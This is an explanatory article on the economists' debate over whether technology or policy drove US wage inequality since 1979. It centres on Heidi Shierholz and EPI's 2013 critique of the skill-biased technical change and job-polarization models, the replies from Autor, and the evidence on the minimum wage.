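# Heidi Shierholz and the Dispute over Technology and US Wage Inequality

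## How technology became the standard explanation of wage inequality, 1979 to 2012

Wage inequality in the United States began to rise at the end of the 1970s, and many labor economists have attributed the rise mainly to technology. They argue that computers and other new methods of production widened wage gaps by raising employers' demand for educated workers or by taking over the routine work that had supported middle-wage jobs. Heidi Shierholz, a labor economist at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, rejects that account. With Lawrence Mishel and John Schmitt, she wrote *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), which tests the technology models against the wage data and finds that they do not fit. She and her co-authors instead blame policy, including a lower real minimum wage and weaker unions.

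The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If wages diverged because too few workers had the skills that new technology required, the country needs more graduates, which is what economists in the technology camp have generally recommended. An earlier draft of the 2013 paper, *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, noted how much influence the technology account had gained among policymakers, "at least on the center-left".

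Shierholz earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan and taught at the University of Toronto before Mishel, then president of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), recruited her in 2007. According to her EPI biography, she left in 2014 to become chief economist at the Department of Labor under President Obama, returned to EPI in 2017 as policy director, and has been president since 2021.

### Two wage gaps

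Much of the dispute concerns two ratios. The 50/10 wage gap is the median hourly wage divided by the 10th-percentile wage (90 percent of workers earn more than this). The 90/50 wage gap is the 90th-percentile wage divided by the median. The main source for both is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of households.

Both gaps widened in the 1980s. The gap at the bottom grew most among women, whose 50/10 gap went from 1.47 in 1979 to 1.91 in 1988, according to Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt. Women's 10th-percentile wage fell 17 percent over those years, while their median rose 8 percent. Among men, the 50/10 gap grew less, from 2.04 in 1979 to 2.28 in 1986, partly because the male median was also falling.

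The 50/10 gap stopped widening in the late 1980s and shrank somewhat in the 1990s. The 90/50 gap kept growing through the 1990s, though more slowly after 1993 for men and after 1994 for women. Any single-cause explanation of wage inequality has to account for why low-wage workers lost ground to the middle for most of a decade and then stopped, while high-wage workers kept pulling away from both.

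Economists also follow the college wage premium, the percentage by which college graduates' wages exceed those of high school graduates. They usually express its changes in log points, each of which is close to one percent when changes are small. The premium rose steeply in the 1980s and more slowly from the early 1990s. Economists built the first technology models to explain this premium.

### The canonical model

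Those models rely on skill-biased technical change (SBTC), a change in production methods that raises demand for more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones at given relative wages. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of technology. It excludes new consumer gadgets, which may be made in old-fashioned factories, and cheap communications that let firms move work abroad, which economists count under trade.

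What economists later called the canonical model divides the workforce in two, college and non-college. Employers can replace one group with the other, but imperfectly. Technology multiplies the productivity of each group, by a factor A<sub>H</sub> for college workers and A<sub>L</sub> for the rest. If H and L stand for the supplies of the two kinds of labor, and competition makes each group's wage equal to what its last hour of work adds to output, then the ratio of the two wages follows this equation, as Daron Acemoglu and David Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, derive it:

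ln(w<sub>H</sub>/w<sub>L</sub>) = constant + ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(A<sub>H</sub>/A<sub>L</sub>) − (1/σ) × ln(H/L)

Taken as a change from one year to the next, it becomes simpler:

change in premium = (1/σ) × (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply)

Relative demand here grows (σ − 1) times as fast as A<sub>H</sub>/A<sub>L</sub>. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can substitute between college and non-college workers. When σ is high, a shortage of graduates has little effect on their pay because other workers can fill in. Most estimates of σ for these two groups lie between 1.4 and 2.

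Suppose σ is 1.5 and technology raises the relative demand for graduates by 4 log points a year. If their relative supply grows by 3 log points a year, demand grows 1 point faster than supply, and the premium rises by 1/1.5, or 0.67 log points a year. If supply grows by 5, the premium falls by 0.67, even though technology advances at the same speed. The metaphor of a race between education and technology, which goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, describes how inequality can fall for decades despite steady technical progress, until growth in schooling slows.

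Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987*, applied the idea to American data. They found that demand for educated workers had grown rapidly over the long run and that the college wage premium varied with how fast new graduates arrived. Acemoglu and Autor repeated the exercise and estimated that the premium would have risen 2.7 log points a year if relative supply had not changed, and that each extra log point of relative supply lowered it by 0.61 log points. These estimates imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.6, and that the relative supply of college labor had to grow about 4.4 log points a year to keep the premium level. Supply growth slowed in the late 1970s, and the premium turned sharply upward.

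Claudia Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, extended the analysis back to 1890. They argued that the spread of high schools from about 1910 did much to narrow pay gaps between education groups up to 1980, and that slower growth in the supply of college-educated workers after 1980 was a major reason the gaps then widened sharply. They acknowledged that institutions also mattered at certain points, especially in the 1940s and the late 1970s.

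The model thus accounts for most of the movement in the college wage premium over a century with only two time series, one of relative wages and one of relative supply, and this largely explains its standing. But neither series measures technology. The demand term is usually a straight line through time, and economists attribute its slope to technical change because they can think of no better candidate. A good fit shows that something raised graduates' relative pay at a fairly steady rate after accounting for supply, but it cannot show that computers were the cause.

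### Objections on timing

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt trace the first challenges to that link to Mishel and Jared Bernstein, who argued in 1994 and 1998 that technology had changed production throughout the twentieth century, for much of that time without a corresponding rise in inequality. Taken alone, this is a limited objection to the canonical model, in which technical change is steady and the turning point comes from a change in the supply of skills. It is a stronger objection to the more popular version, in which a computer revolution suddenly accelerated technical change.

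David Howell objected in 1994 that the largest increase in wage inequality came between 1979 and 1982, before personal computers had transformed many workplaces. A defender of the race model can again answer that the model requires only a trend, not a particular machine. But this answer gives up the most concrete evidence that the trend is technological.

The technology explanation fit the 1990s less well. David Card and John DiNardo pointed out in 2002 that inequality grew more slowly just as computers were spreading through offices, and that the theory also had trouble explaining wage differences by gender, race and age. Mishel, Bernstein and Schmitt had argued in 1997 that if technology hurt the unskilled, the gap between median and 10th-percentile wages should have kept widening, yet it had been stable or falling for both sexes since 1986 or 1987. Between 1989 and 1995, real wages were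 flat or down for the bottom 80 percent of men and the bottom 70 percent of women. This looks like a small group at the top pulling away from everyone else, whereas the theory had led people to expect a small unskilled group to fall behind the majority.

### Where the model broke down

By 2012 some leading theorists of technology and wages agreed with much of this. Acemoglu and Autor's paper is an admiring review of Goldin and Katz's book, but it also details what the canonical model gets wrong. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt group these errors into three failures.

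Fitted to data from 1963 to 1987, the model tracks the college premium well until 1992, but it predicts a rise of 25 log points from 1992 to 2008, when the actual rise was 12. Re-estimating the model over the whole period improves the fit but raises σ to about 2.9, well outside the usual range. If the demand trend is instead allowed to change, σ returns to between 1.6 and 1.8, and the growth of demand for graduates slows sometime in the 1990s. Acemoglu and Autor found this slowdown hard to reconcile with "common intuitions" about a decade of rapid computerization. Card and DiNardo had made much the same point ten years earlier.

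The two-group model also fails to predict how the two wage gaps changed after 1988. With only two kinds of worker, there is in effect one price of skill, and a rise in that price should stretch the whole wage distribution. Men's wages fit this pattern from 1974 to 1988, when they grew steadily faster from the lowest percentiles to the highest. From 1988 to 2008, however, they grew fastest at the top and more slowly around the middle than at the bottom. The model can reproduce this only with special assumptions about how ability is spread within each group, an approach Acemoglu and Autor called ad hoc.

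The most basic problem for the canonical model is that some workers' pay fell. The model can explain why graduates did relatively better, but in it any improvement in technology raises the real wages of both groups, whichever it favors, because the two kinds of labor work together. Yet between 1979 and 1992 real earnings fell by 12 log points for men who had finished high school or had some college, and by 20 for men who had dropped out of high school. Much of the rise in the premium came from these losses. Men with exactly a four-year degree gained only 13 log points in the three decades to 2008.

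Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt add two weaknesses that the review omits. Much of the growth in inequality occurred among workers with similar education and experience, which a premium between education groups cannot capture, and the model does not explain the rapid rise in pay of the top 1 percent.

### The tasks framework

Acemoglu and Autor responded differently to the same failures, keeping technology as the driving force but changing the account of what it does. Their tasks framework grew out of a 2003 paper in which Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane examined what computers do at work. Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney applied the idea to wage trends in 2006, and Acemoglu and Autor gave it a full mathematical form in 2011.

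The task-based model differs from the canonical model mainly by separating skills from tasks. A task is a piece of work that produces output, and a skill is a worker's capacity to perform tasks. The canonical model treats the two as the same thing. Separating them makes it possible to model machines taking over tasks that workers used to do.

The framework sorts tasks into three kinds:

- **Routine tasks** follow rules that a programmer can write down. Clerks, bookkeepers and many production workers do them, mostly for middling wages. Computers replace this work directly.
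- **Non-routine cognitive tasks** call for judgment and problem-solving, as in the work of managers, lawyers and doctors. Computers complement these workers by making information and calculation cheap.
- **Non-routine manual tasks**, such as cleaning and preparing food, need eyes and hands more than schooling. Computers of the period did them badly. Acemoglu and Autor cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that a machine could more easily play checkers at an adult's level than match a one-year-old in perception and movement.

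The formal model ranks all tasks from simplest to most complex. Low-skilled workers have their greatest advantage in the simplest tasks, high-skilled workers in the most complex, and middle-skilled workers in between. Two boundaries divide the tasks among the three groups, each falling at the task that the groups on either side could do at equal cost. If computers become cheap enough to take over tasks in the middle, the middle-skilled workers who did them must look for work at tasks that suit them less well, and their pay falls relative to both other groups. Cheaper routine work also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Total output rises, but the displaced group's real wages can fall, which could not happen in the canonical model.

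This explanation predicts job polarization, which is faster employment growth in high-wage and low-wage occupations than in middle-wage ones, and wage polarization, which is the same pattern in pay. On a graph that ranks occupations or wages from lowest to highest, growth should form a U shape.

The second prediction is less certain than the first. Displaced clerks and machine operators who take jobs as cleaners or kitchen staff compete with the people already there. How much downward pressure this puts on low wages depends on which boundary moves more, which the theory alone does not determine. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought on the impact*, a summary of a later retrospective by Autor, describes the influx as pushing down wages at the bottom. In that case, low-wage workers can still gain relative to middle-wage workers, but only if middle-wage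 workers' pay falls more.

Employment data for the 1990s seemed to support the technology explanation. Acemoglu and Autor ranked 318 occupations by their average wage in 1980 and plotted how each one's share of employment changed. Between 1979 and 1989, growth in employment share rose almost steadily with the wage. Between 1990 and 2007, growth was strong in both low-wage and high-wage occupations, and nearly as fast at the 10th percentile as at the 80th. Sales, office, production and operative jobs together fell from 58.9 percent of employment in 1979 to 47.5 percent in 2007. Middle-wage occupations also lost share in all 16 European countries for which Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons had data from 1993 to 2006, which suggests a cause that was not peculiar to the United States. Computers may not have been the only cause, since routine tasks are also the easiest to send abroad.

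The model was, "to some degree", Acemoglu and Autor acknowledged, "purpose-built" to interpret the puzzles. Its agreement with the facts that inspired it is therefore weak evidence. A real test would need data from other decades, or some sign that changes in employment were moving wages, since two U-shapes in the same decade could have separate causes.

The framework's explanation depended mostly on the bottom of the labor market. Middle-wage occupations had been shrinking and high-wage ones growing in the 1980s too, and wage growth above the median followed nearly the same pattern in both periods. The change came in the lower half, where the 50/10 gap stopped widening. The framework could explain this only if demand for low-wage workers had strengthened.

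In a paper that circulated from 2010 and appeared in 2013, Autor and David Dorn argued that rising employment and wages in service occupations such as food preparation, janitorial work and security accounted for a substantial share of polarization between 1980 and 2005, and of the growth at the lower end of the earnings distribution. These occupations, which in Autor and Dorn's definition exclude police and firefighters, made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt reasoned that so small a group could have stopped the 50/10 gap from widening in the late 1980s only if its expansion had picked up at that time.

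## The 2013 test of job polarization and the replies to it

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt presented a draft of their paper at the economists' annual meeting in January 2013, where Autor was the discussant. They published the final version of *Don't Blame the Robots* on November 19 of that year. They argued, more modestly than the title suggests, only that the canonical model and the tasks framework fail to explain the changes in wages. They took no position on whether computers had caused job polarization, and they allowed that technology might have caused the wage changes.

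They also accepted that technology had for decades been moving employment toward white-collar work and raising the level of education employers want. But they thought workers' education had kept pace, so the race between education and technology since 1979 had been "roughly a tie" and no shortage of skills had pushed inequality up.

### The data and the occupation codes

Earlier studies of job polarization relied on the census, taken every ten years, and on its annual supplement, the American Community Survey. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt used the Current Population Survey, which has smaller samples but measures hourly pay better and covers every year. They matched occupations over time with Autor's computer programs and reproduced his employment shares almost exactly.

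The CPS adopted new occupation codes in 1983 and 2003, and annual figures show jumps in employment shares in both years that comparisons across whole decades had hidden. Middle-wage occupations, which were losing about half a percentage point of employment a year, appear to gain 1.1 points in 1983. "Don't Blame the Robots" replaces the change in each of those two years with the average annual change over the two years before and the two years after. This adjustment is a guess, and a less reliable one for 1983, when the economy was coming out of a deep recession. With it, the loss of middle-wage employment in the 1980s grows from 3.9 to 5.6 points, and the gain in low-wage service employment between 2000 and 2007 shrinks from 2.3 to 1.3 points.

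### Long trends and sudden turns

Middle-wage occupations had been shrinking long before wage inequality rose. *Don't Blame the Robots* reprints Acemoglu and Autor's own census figures, in which these occupations' share of employment fell from 65.7 percent in 1959 to 60.6 percent in 1979 and 48.0 percent in 2007. The share in high-wage occupations rose from 20.9 to 34.0 percent between 1959 and 2007. The middle therefore shrank both when inequality was stable and when it was rising. But it shrank faster after 1979, by more than 4 points a decade compared with between 2 and 3 before, so the early history weakens the technology explanation without refuting it.

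The annual data from 1979 on are stronger evidence. The table gives the authors' CPS figures for all workers, with changes in occupations' shares in percentage points a year and changes in wage gaps in log points a year.

| Average annual change | 1979–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-wage occupations' share | +0.51 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Middle-wage occupations' share | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
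| Low-wage service occupations' share | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| 90/50 wage gap | +0.72 | +0.54 | +0.57 |
| 50/10 wage gap | +1.52 | −0.61 | +0.01 |

Employment in middle-wage occupations shrank at a fairly even pace, while the 50/10 wage gap widened rapidly and then narrowed. The reversal was largest among women, whose gap widened by 2.2 log points a year in the 1980s and narrowed by about 0.6 a year in the early 1990s. Service occupations' share of women's employment fell slightly in both periods, and it fell faster in the second, when the tasks framework implies it should have grown.

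The authors concluded that steady trends in employment cannot cause sudden turns in wages. That holds only if nothing else changes. Even with a constant effect from technology, wages can change very differently in two decades if the legal minimum wage loses value in one and gains value in the other, or if the supply of graduates starts growing faster. But anyone who defends the technology explanation this way concedes that something other than technology caused the turn in the 50/10 gap, which is what the tasks framework was meant to explain.

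### The U-shaped curve

The standard evidence for job polarization is a graph of employment growth against occupations' initial wages. Researchers rank occupations by initial wage, divide them into 100 groups, and draw a smooth line through the points. In Acemoglu and Autor's version, the line is U-shaped only after the 1980s. In the corrected CPS data, it is U-shaped in both the 1980s and the 1990s, although low-wage occupations still shrink, but by less than middle-wage ones. If polarization was already under way in the 1980s, when the 50/10 gap was widening, its arrival cannot explain why the gap later stopped widening.

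The points also lie far from the line. Its R-squared, the share of the variation it accounts for, is 0.21 for the 1980s, 0.17 for the 1990s and 0.04 for 2000 to 2007.

This measure had already caused a public argument in January 2013, when Dylan Matthews criticized the conference draft on the Washington Post's Wonkblog. The draft gave an R-squared of 0.176 for the 1990s, from a slightly different curve. Matthews thought this impressive and wrote that 17.6 percent of the change in employment shares was "due to technological change". Shierholz answered him in EPI's *Are the job polarization data robust?* By then Autor had suggested weighting occupations by hours worked instead of number of workers, which raised the figure to 0.184. She pointed out that 12 of the 33 lowest-paid groups had lost employment share in the 1990s, when the theory predicted gains, and that 8 of the 34 middle groups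 had gained share. The R-squared for the 2000s was only 0.072, which Matthews had not mentioned.

Shierholz granted that "reasonable minds can disagree" about whether 18 percent is a lot. She asked researchers to publish the individual data points and a measure of fit along with their smooth lines, and credited Alexandru Lefter and Benjamin Sand (2011) with first raising the problem in *Job Polarization in the U.S.* She did not address a more basic mistake in Matthews's sentence. The R-squared measures how closely employment growth follows an occupation's wage rank, so it cannot show that technology, or anything else, is the cause.

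A poor fit is also weaker evidence against polarization than it looks, because occupations grow and shrink for many reasons, which can hide a real tendency. An endnote in *Don't Blame the Robots* reports that the U shape is statistically significant in the 1980s and 1990s. It is not significant in the 2000s, which is more damaging to the theory than the scatter in the earlier decades.

### Wages and jobs after 2000

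Schmitt argued in EPI's *Job polarization in the 2000s?* that Matthews had overlooked the decade that mattered most for policy. In Autor's own graph of census data, the line for the 2000s looks more like an L than a U. Low-wage occupations gained employment share, while middle- and high-wage occupations held steady or lost share. If employment drove wages, workers at the bottom should have gained on the median, and workers at the top should have kept pace with it. Instead, from 2000 to 2007 real wages rose 2.6 percent at the 10th percentile, 2.5 percent at the median and 7.6 percent at the 90th percentile.

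Two details in the final paper complicate this. With the coding correction, only the lowest five percentiles in the bottom half of occupations gained employment share after 2000, so there was less low-wage job growth to raise wages than the census data suggest. Employment also did polarize in the 2000s when measured by broad occupational group, as in the table above, with gains at both ends and losses in the middle. The pattern disappears only when researchers rank detailed occupations by wage. On either measure, though, growth in high-wage occupations slowed sharply while the 90/50 gap kept widening about as fast as before.

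### From jobs to pay

In the tasks framework, computers change the demand for tasks, which changes employment in each occupation, then the occupation's pay, and finally the whole wage distribution. Its proponents had mostly shown that employment and overall wages both polarized in the 1990s. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt examined the links between these two trends. Across the 100 groups of occupations, changes in employment accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in wage changes in each of the three periods. For individual occupations, the figure was 3 or 4 percent. Changes in occupations' wages accounted for 12 percent of the variation in wage growth along the overall distribution in the 1980s, and for less than 3 percent after that.

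The 1990s fit the theory better than any other decade, but only partly. Pay rose fastest in the lowest-paid 30 percent of occupations, as predicted. In the upper half, high-wage occupations added jobs, but their average pay grew no faster than that of middle-wage occupations, while among all workers wages grew fastest for the very highest earners.

It is easy to read too much into the 1 percent figure, because employment and wages depend on supply as well as demand. Suppose demand for workers in an occupation shifts by d percent and the supply of people willing to do the work shifts by s percent. Let η stand for how strongly employers cut back when the wage rises, and ε for how strongly a higher wage attracts workers. Then, for small changes:

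change in wage = (d − s)/(η + ε)

change in employment = (εd + ηs)/(η + ε)

If η and ε both equal 1, demand growth of 4 percent adds 2 percentage points to an occupation's wage growth. If supply grows by 0, 4 and 6 percent in three occupations with this demand growth, employment grows by 2, 4 and 5 percent respectively, and wages change by +2, 0 and −1 percent. Wages fall in the occupation where employment grows fastest, even though demand grew equally in all three.

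A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with demand having large effects on wages. The result does undermine inferring wage trends directly from job counts, a practice the authors explicitly warned against. To defend the tasks framework, its supporters would have to measure shifts in labor supply.

### Inequality within occupations

The last main test concerns within-occupation inequality, meaning wage differences among people in the same detailed occupation. The authors divided workers among more than 250 occupations and calculated how much of the rise in wage variance came from differences between occupations, after controlling for age, region, marital status and race. For men, these differences accounted for 47 percent of the rise in the 1980s, 33 percent from 1989 to 2000, and 17 percent from 2000 to 2007. For women, the figures were 53, 6 and 10 percent.

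These numbers depend on the method. An older workforce has more unequal pay within occupations even if nothing else changes. When the authors adjusted for such shifts in the makeup of the workforce, the share of the 1989 to 2000 rise in men's wage variance that neither occupation nor demographic traits could explain fell from 81 to 26 percent. The adjusted share was 56 percent for men from 2000 to 2007 and about 55 percent for women in both periods. So "most" is a fair description for women after 1989 and for men after 2000, but for men in the 1990s it depends on the adjustment.

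The claim that occupations became less important in setting wages also needs qualifying, because a 1994 redesign of the CPS coincided with a visible drop in the share of wage variation that occupations explain. When the changes in 1983 and 1994 are excluded, that share rose for both sexes in the 1990s, though more slowly than in the 1980s, and it still fell after 2000.

According to Dean Baker, Schmitt's colleague at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), Autor told Matthews that technical change could be responsible for much of the inequality within occupations. Baker agreed in CEPR's *Wage Inequality* (2013) that this was possible, but replied that a theory about changing demand for different occupations does not address it. Baker was right about this. New software may well raise the pay of the best accountants relative to other accountants, but data on how many accountants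 and clerks are employed cannot show that it did.

The exchange also turned to motives. Autor told Matthews that Mishel and his group "hate technical change as an explanation of anything", and that he thought this was because it is "not amenable to policy". Baker answered that the opposite view has rich and powerful adherents, and noted that the Hamilton Project, which had published a paper by Autor, got most of its funding from the former Treasury secretary Robert Rubin. Baker did not accuse Autor of altering his research, and he concluded that both sides should stick to the evidence. The final paper nonetheless thanks Autor for his data and for a "lively and helpful discussion".

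### Autor's revision in 2014

Autor gave a fuller answer in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor 2014), which he presented in August 2014 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's symposium in Jackson Hole. The title refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Programmers therefore cannot write down rules for much of what people do at work.

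He conceded that employment growth in high-wage occupations had slowed after 2000 for reasons the theory did not explain, and he cited Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt among those who had noticed. He wrote that in the 2000s the U shape "came increasingly to resemble a downward ramp". Between 2000 and 2007, employment grew fastest in low-wage manual occupations, while wages there mostly fell.

He still claimed that computers had polarized employment, and noted that middle-skill occupations had kept shrinking, to 46 percent of employment in 2012. But he no longer expected wages to polarize too, except when labor markets are tight.

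In Autor's account, computers make professionals and managers more productive, and demand for their services has grown with their output. New entrants need years of training, so higher demand mostly raises pay. Computers do little for the productivity of cleaners or home health aides. Richer households may buy more of these services, but almost anyone can take these jobs, including clerks and machine operators who have lost their own. Higher demand therefore adds jobs with little or no increase in pay. Autor's "strong hunch" was that this extra supply of workers explained why manual wages fell after 1999, and he cited three studies in which middle-skill workers had moved into manual jobs.

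This is the case in the equations above where supply grows faster than demand. It makes the framework consistent with the weak link between jobs and pay, but weakens its original explanation for the narrowing of the 50/10 gap in the 1990s, which was rising demand for low-wage work. In the revised version, such demand raises pay only when workers are scarce, so the explanation depends in large part on the state of the economy.

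Mishel welcomed the paper in EPI's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, but he overstated how far Autor had moved. Two sentences he attributed to Autor, which reject technology as an explanation of wage patterns, are headings from the summary of the 2013 EPI paper. Mishel argued more convincingly that workers crowding into low-wage jobs might explain the 2000s, but that supply does not readily explain why wages in those jobs kept pace with wages in middle-wage jobs in the 1980s, did much better in the 1990s and did much worse afterward. Nor does it explain inequality within occupations.

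The two sides also disagreed about service occupations, which were central to Autor and Dorn's version of the theory. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt found that real wages in these jobs rose 15.2 percent from 1995 to 2000, when their share of employment was flat, and fell 6.2 percent from 2000 to 2007, when the share grew. They thought that low unemployment and the minimum-wage increases of 1996 and 1997 were at least as plausible an explanation for the earlier gains. They also suspected that the growth in service jobs in census data for the 1990s was an artifact of new occupation codes.

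Autor called their critique "for the most part extremely careful" and agreed that no one can build fully consistent occupation counts over several decades. But he found their corrected figures anomalous and stressed that workers with no more than a high school education had clearly moved from routine jobs into service jobs. The 2013 paper puts the share of these workers in service jobs at 13.7 percent in 1979 and 18.3 percent in 1999, and attributes most of the rise to the shrinking number of less-educated workers. Autor could not see why a shrinking group should become more concentrated in service work.

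The arithmetic supports the EPI side. Multiplied out, the paper's percentages put less-educated service workers at about 8 percent of the whole workforce in both years, while all less-educated workers fell from 58 to 42 percent. Service jobs made up a larger share of less-educated workers' employment because that group had become a smaller part of the workforce. This is compatible with Autor's view that routine jobs were closing to these workers, but it doesn't show that demand for service work was rising.

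### Other causes, and the recovery

Lisa Lynch, in her commentary on *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* at the same symposium, found Autor's account "thoughtful and compelling" but too narrow. She repeated several of the 2013 paper's points, including the long history of polarization and the growth of inequality within occupations. She also cited an estimate by Alan Manning, Christopher Smith and Autor himself, the leading proponent of the tasks framework, that the falling real minimum wage caused 35 to 45 percent of the growth in the gap between median and 10th-percentile wages from 1979 to 1988.

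Lynch polled the symposium's presenters on the causes of rising wage inequality since 1973, repeating a poll that the economist Alan Krueger had taken at a 1994 conference. Both groups attributed somewhat less than half of the rise to technology. The share attributed to international trade grew from about 12 percent in Krueger's poll to almost 20 percent in hers. She called the poll "completely unscientific", but it suggests that the specialists she asked had never held the single-cause view common in the press.

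Shierholz returned to the subject in 2016, while she was chief economist at the Department of Labor, in a post called "The Myth of Job Polarization". DeLong (2016), in *Must-Read*, reprinted part of it. She sorted jobs by wage. In the first years after the Great Recession, jobs paying $10 an hour or less had grown strongly and middle-wage jobs weakly, which she described as typical of a recovery with much labor market slack, meaning more unemployment than the economy needs. After 2013, the number of workers in very low-wage jobs fell notably. Growth was extremely strong in jobs paying $12 to $18 an hour, about as expected in those paying $19 to $35, and strong in those paying more.

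Data from a few years of recovery can show that what looked like polarization was partly the business cycle, but they cannot establish what happened over three decades. Sorting by pay also measures something different from sorting by occupation. A kitchen worker whose wage goes from $10 to $12 leaves the very low-wage group without changing jobs. Still, her evidence is consistent with the exception Autor had made two years earlier, that low-wage workers do gain in tight labor markets.

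## The case that policy held wages down, and the evidence for it

*Don't Blame the Robots* was mainly a critique. Shierholz and her colleagues set out their own explanation in other works of the same years. In *The State of Working America* (12th edition, 2012), Shierholz, Mishel, Josh Bivens and Elise Gould, all of EPI, blamed a series of government choices since the late 1970s. In their account, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage and let employers fight unions more aggressively. Trade policy exposed workers to competition from much poorer countries on bad terms, and policymakers tolerated too much unemployment. Deregulation of industries such as trucking and airlines held down middle-class pay, while financial deregulation and lower top tax rates helped bankers and executives claim more.

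These choices include failures to act. Congress left the minimum wage at the same dollar amount from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, so its purchasing power fell without a vote to cut it.

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt made the boldest version of the claim in their 2014 article *Wage Inequality: A Story of Policy Choices*. They wrote in the introduction, quoted in Schmitt (2014), that policy can "explain the entire rise of economic inequality since the late 1970s".

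In *Raising America's Pay*, which the Economic Policy Institute published the same year, Bivens, Gould, Mishel and Shierholz matched each wage gap to the policies most likely to have moved it. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile widened in the 1980s, when the real minimum wage fell 30 percent and unemployment was high. They attributed the gap between the 95th percentile and the median (the 95/50 gap) to trade, unemployment, deregulation and weaker unions, and the rise of the top 1 percent to executive pay and finance. They conceded that the race between education and technology fit the upper half of the distribution reasonably well until 1995, because the college wage premium had grown about as fast as the 95/50 gap. But from 1995 to 2013, the premium grew by 0.38 log points a year and the 95/50 gap by 0.74.

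### Putting numbers on the policies

EPI published its fullest accounting seven years later, in a paper Shierholz did not write. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) examined why the median worker's pay had grown more slowly than productivity, the value that an average hour of work produces. From 1979 to 2017, net productivity grew 56 percent, while median hourly compensation, including benefits, grew 13 percent. Mishel and Bivens estimated how much each of several factors had lowered the median wage by 2017.

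| Factor | Effect on median wage | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Excess unemployment | 10.0% | Past relationship between unemployment and wage growth |
| Weaker unions | 7.9% | Unpublished calculation by the economist Thomas Lemieux |
| Globalization | 5.6% | Bivens's estimate for workers without a four-year degree |
| Large buyers squeezing their suppliers | 3.4% | A study of publicly owned nonfinancial firms |
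| Outsourcing to contractors | 2.25% | Assumes 15 percent of jobs moved to workplaces that pay 15 percent less |
| Noncompete agreements | 2.25% | Research on contracts that bar workers from joining competitors |
| Lost overtime rights and misclassification as contractors | 1.3% | The authors' own estimates |
| Minimum wage | 0 | Assumes no effect as high as the median |
| Automation, 1995–2017 | 0 | Inferred from slower growth in demand for graduates |

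The effects add up to 32.7 percent. Mishel and Bivens divided this by the 43-point gap and concluded that these factors explain 76 percent of it. But the effects are percentages of the 2017 wage, while the gap is a percentage of the 1979 wage. Median pay in 2017 would have had to be 38 percent higher to match productivity, so the same estimates would account for 86 percent of the gap.

The inputs are a bigger problem than the division. The first three estimates, which make up most of the total, rest on substantial research, but Mishel and Bivens themselves call the outsourcing figure speculative. They inferred the zero for automation, rather than measuring it, from slower growth in demand for graduates since the mid-1990s, but demand was still growing. They gave no figure for automation before 1995, although that is when the technology explanation fits best.

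### The minimum wage

A minimum wage raises the pay of workers who would otherwise earn less. It matters most at the bottom of the wage distribution, and more for women than for men because more women earn close to it.

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. In October 2026, it bought what $4.63 had bought in July 2009, a fall of 36 percent. This calculation uses the Consumer Price Index, which rose from 215.4 in July 2009 to 276.6 in October 2021. The index then rose another 22 percent, to about 337, by October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* (2026) gives a loss of 30 percent, probably in part because it uses a different price index. Zipperer's EPI data series, *Real value of the minimum wage (adjusted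 for inflation)*, uses a chained index, which rises more slowly because it allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. It shows that the federal minimum was worth 41 percent less in January 2025 than in 1968.

Many workers now have a state minimum wage above the federal $7.25, which still applies in only 20 states, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low* (2026). In *The $7.25 Minimum Wage Myth*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, Bourne and Miller (2026) found that the population-weighted average of state and federal minimums had risen from $7.45 in 2010 to $12.13, a real gain of 8 percent. The federal minimum is therefore a poor guide to recent changes in the national wage distribution. It is a much better guide to changes in the 1980s, because almost no state had a higher minimum until 1986.

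How much the minimum wage contributed to inequality in that decade depends on spillovers, meaning raises for workers who already earn slightly more than the minimum. An employer who has to raise the pay of new cashiers may also raise the pay of experienced ones to preserve the difference. No more than 10 percent of hours worked were paid at or below the minimum in any year from 1979 to 2012, so without spillovers the minimum could hardly have moved the 10th-percentile wage.

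David Lee (1999) estimated the effect of the falling federal minimum wage by comparing states. The same minimum is closer to typical pay in Mississippi, where wages are low, than in a high-wage state. Lee measured the log difference between the minimum and each state's median wage, and examined how it varied with inequality in the lower half of the state's wage distribution. He concluded that the falling minimum accounted for more than the whole increase in the 50/10 gap from 1979 to 1988, so the gap would have narrowed if the minimum had kept its value.

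Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to U.S. Wage Inequality*, found a flaw in this method. The state's median wage enters both sides of the comparison:

ln(10th-percentile wage) − ln(median wage), compared with ln(minimum wage) − ln(median wage)

Suppose sampling error makes a state's median wage look 2 percent too high in one year. The 10th-percentile wage then appears 2 percent further below the median, and so does the minimum wage. The two gaps move together even if the minimum has no effect on anyone's pay. When Autor and his co-authors ran this kind of comparison on data through 2012, they also found a strong association between the minimum wage and pay near the top of the distribution, which suggests that the method was detecting something other than the minimum wage's effect.

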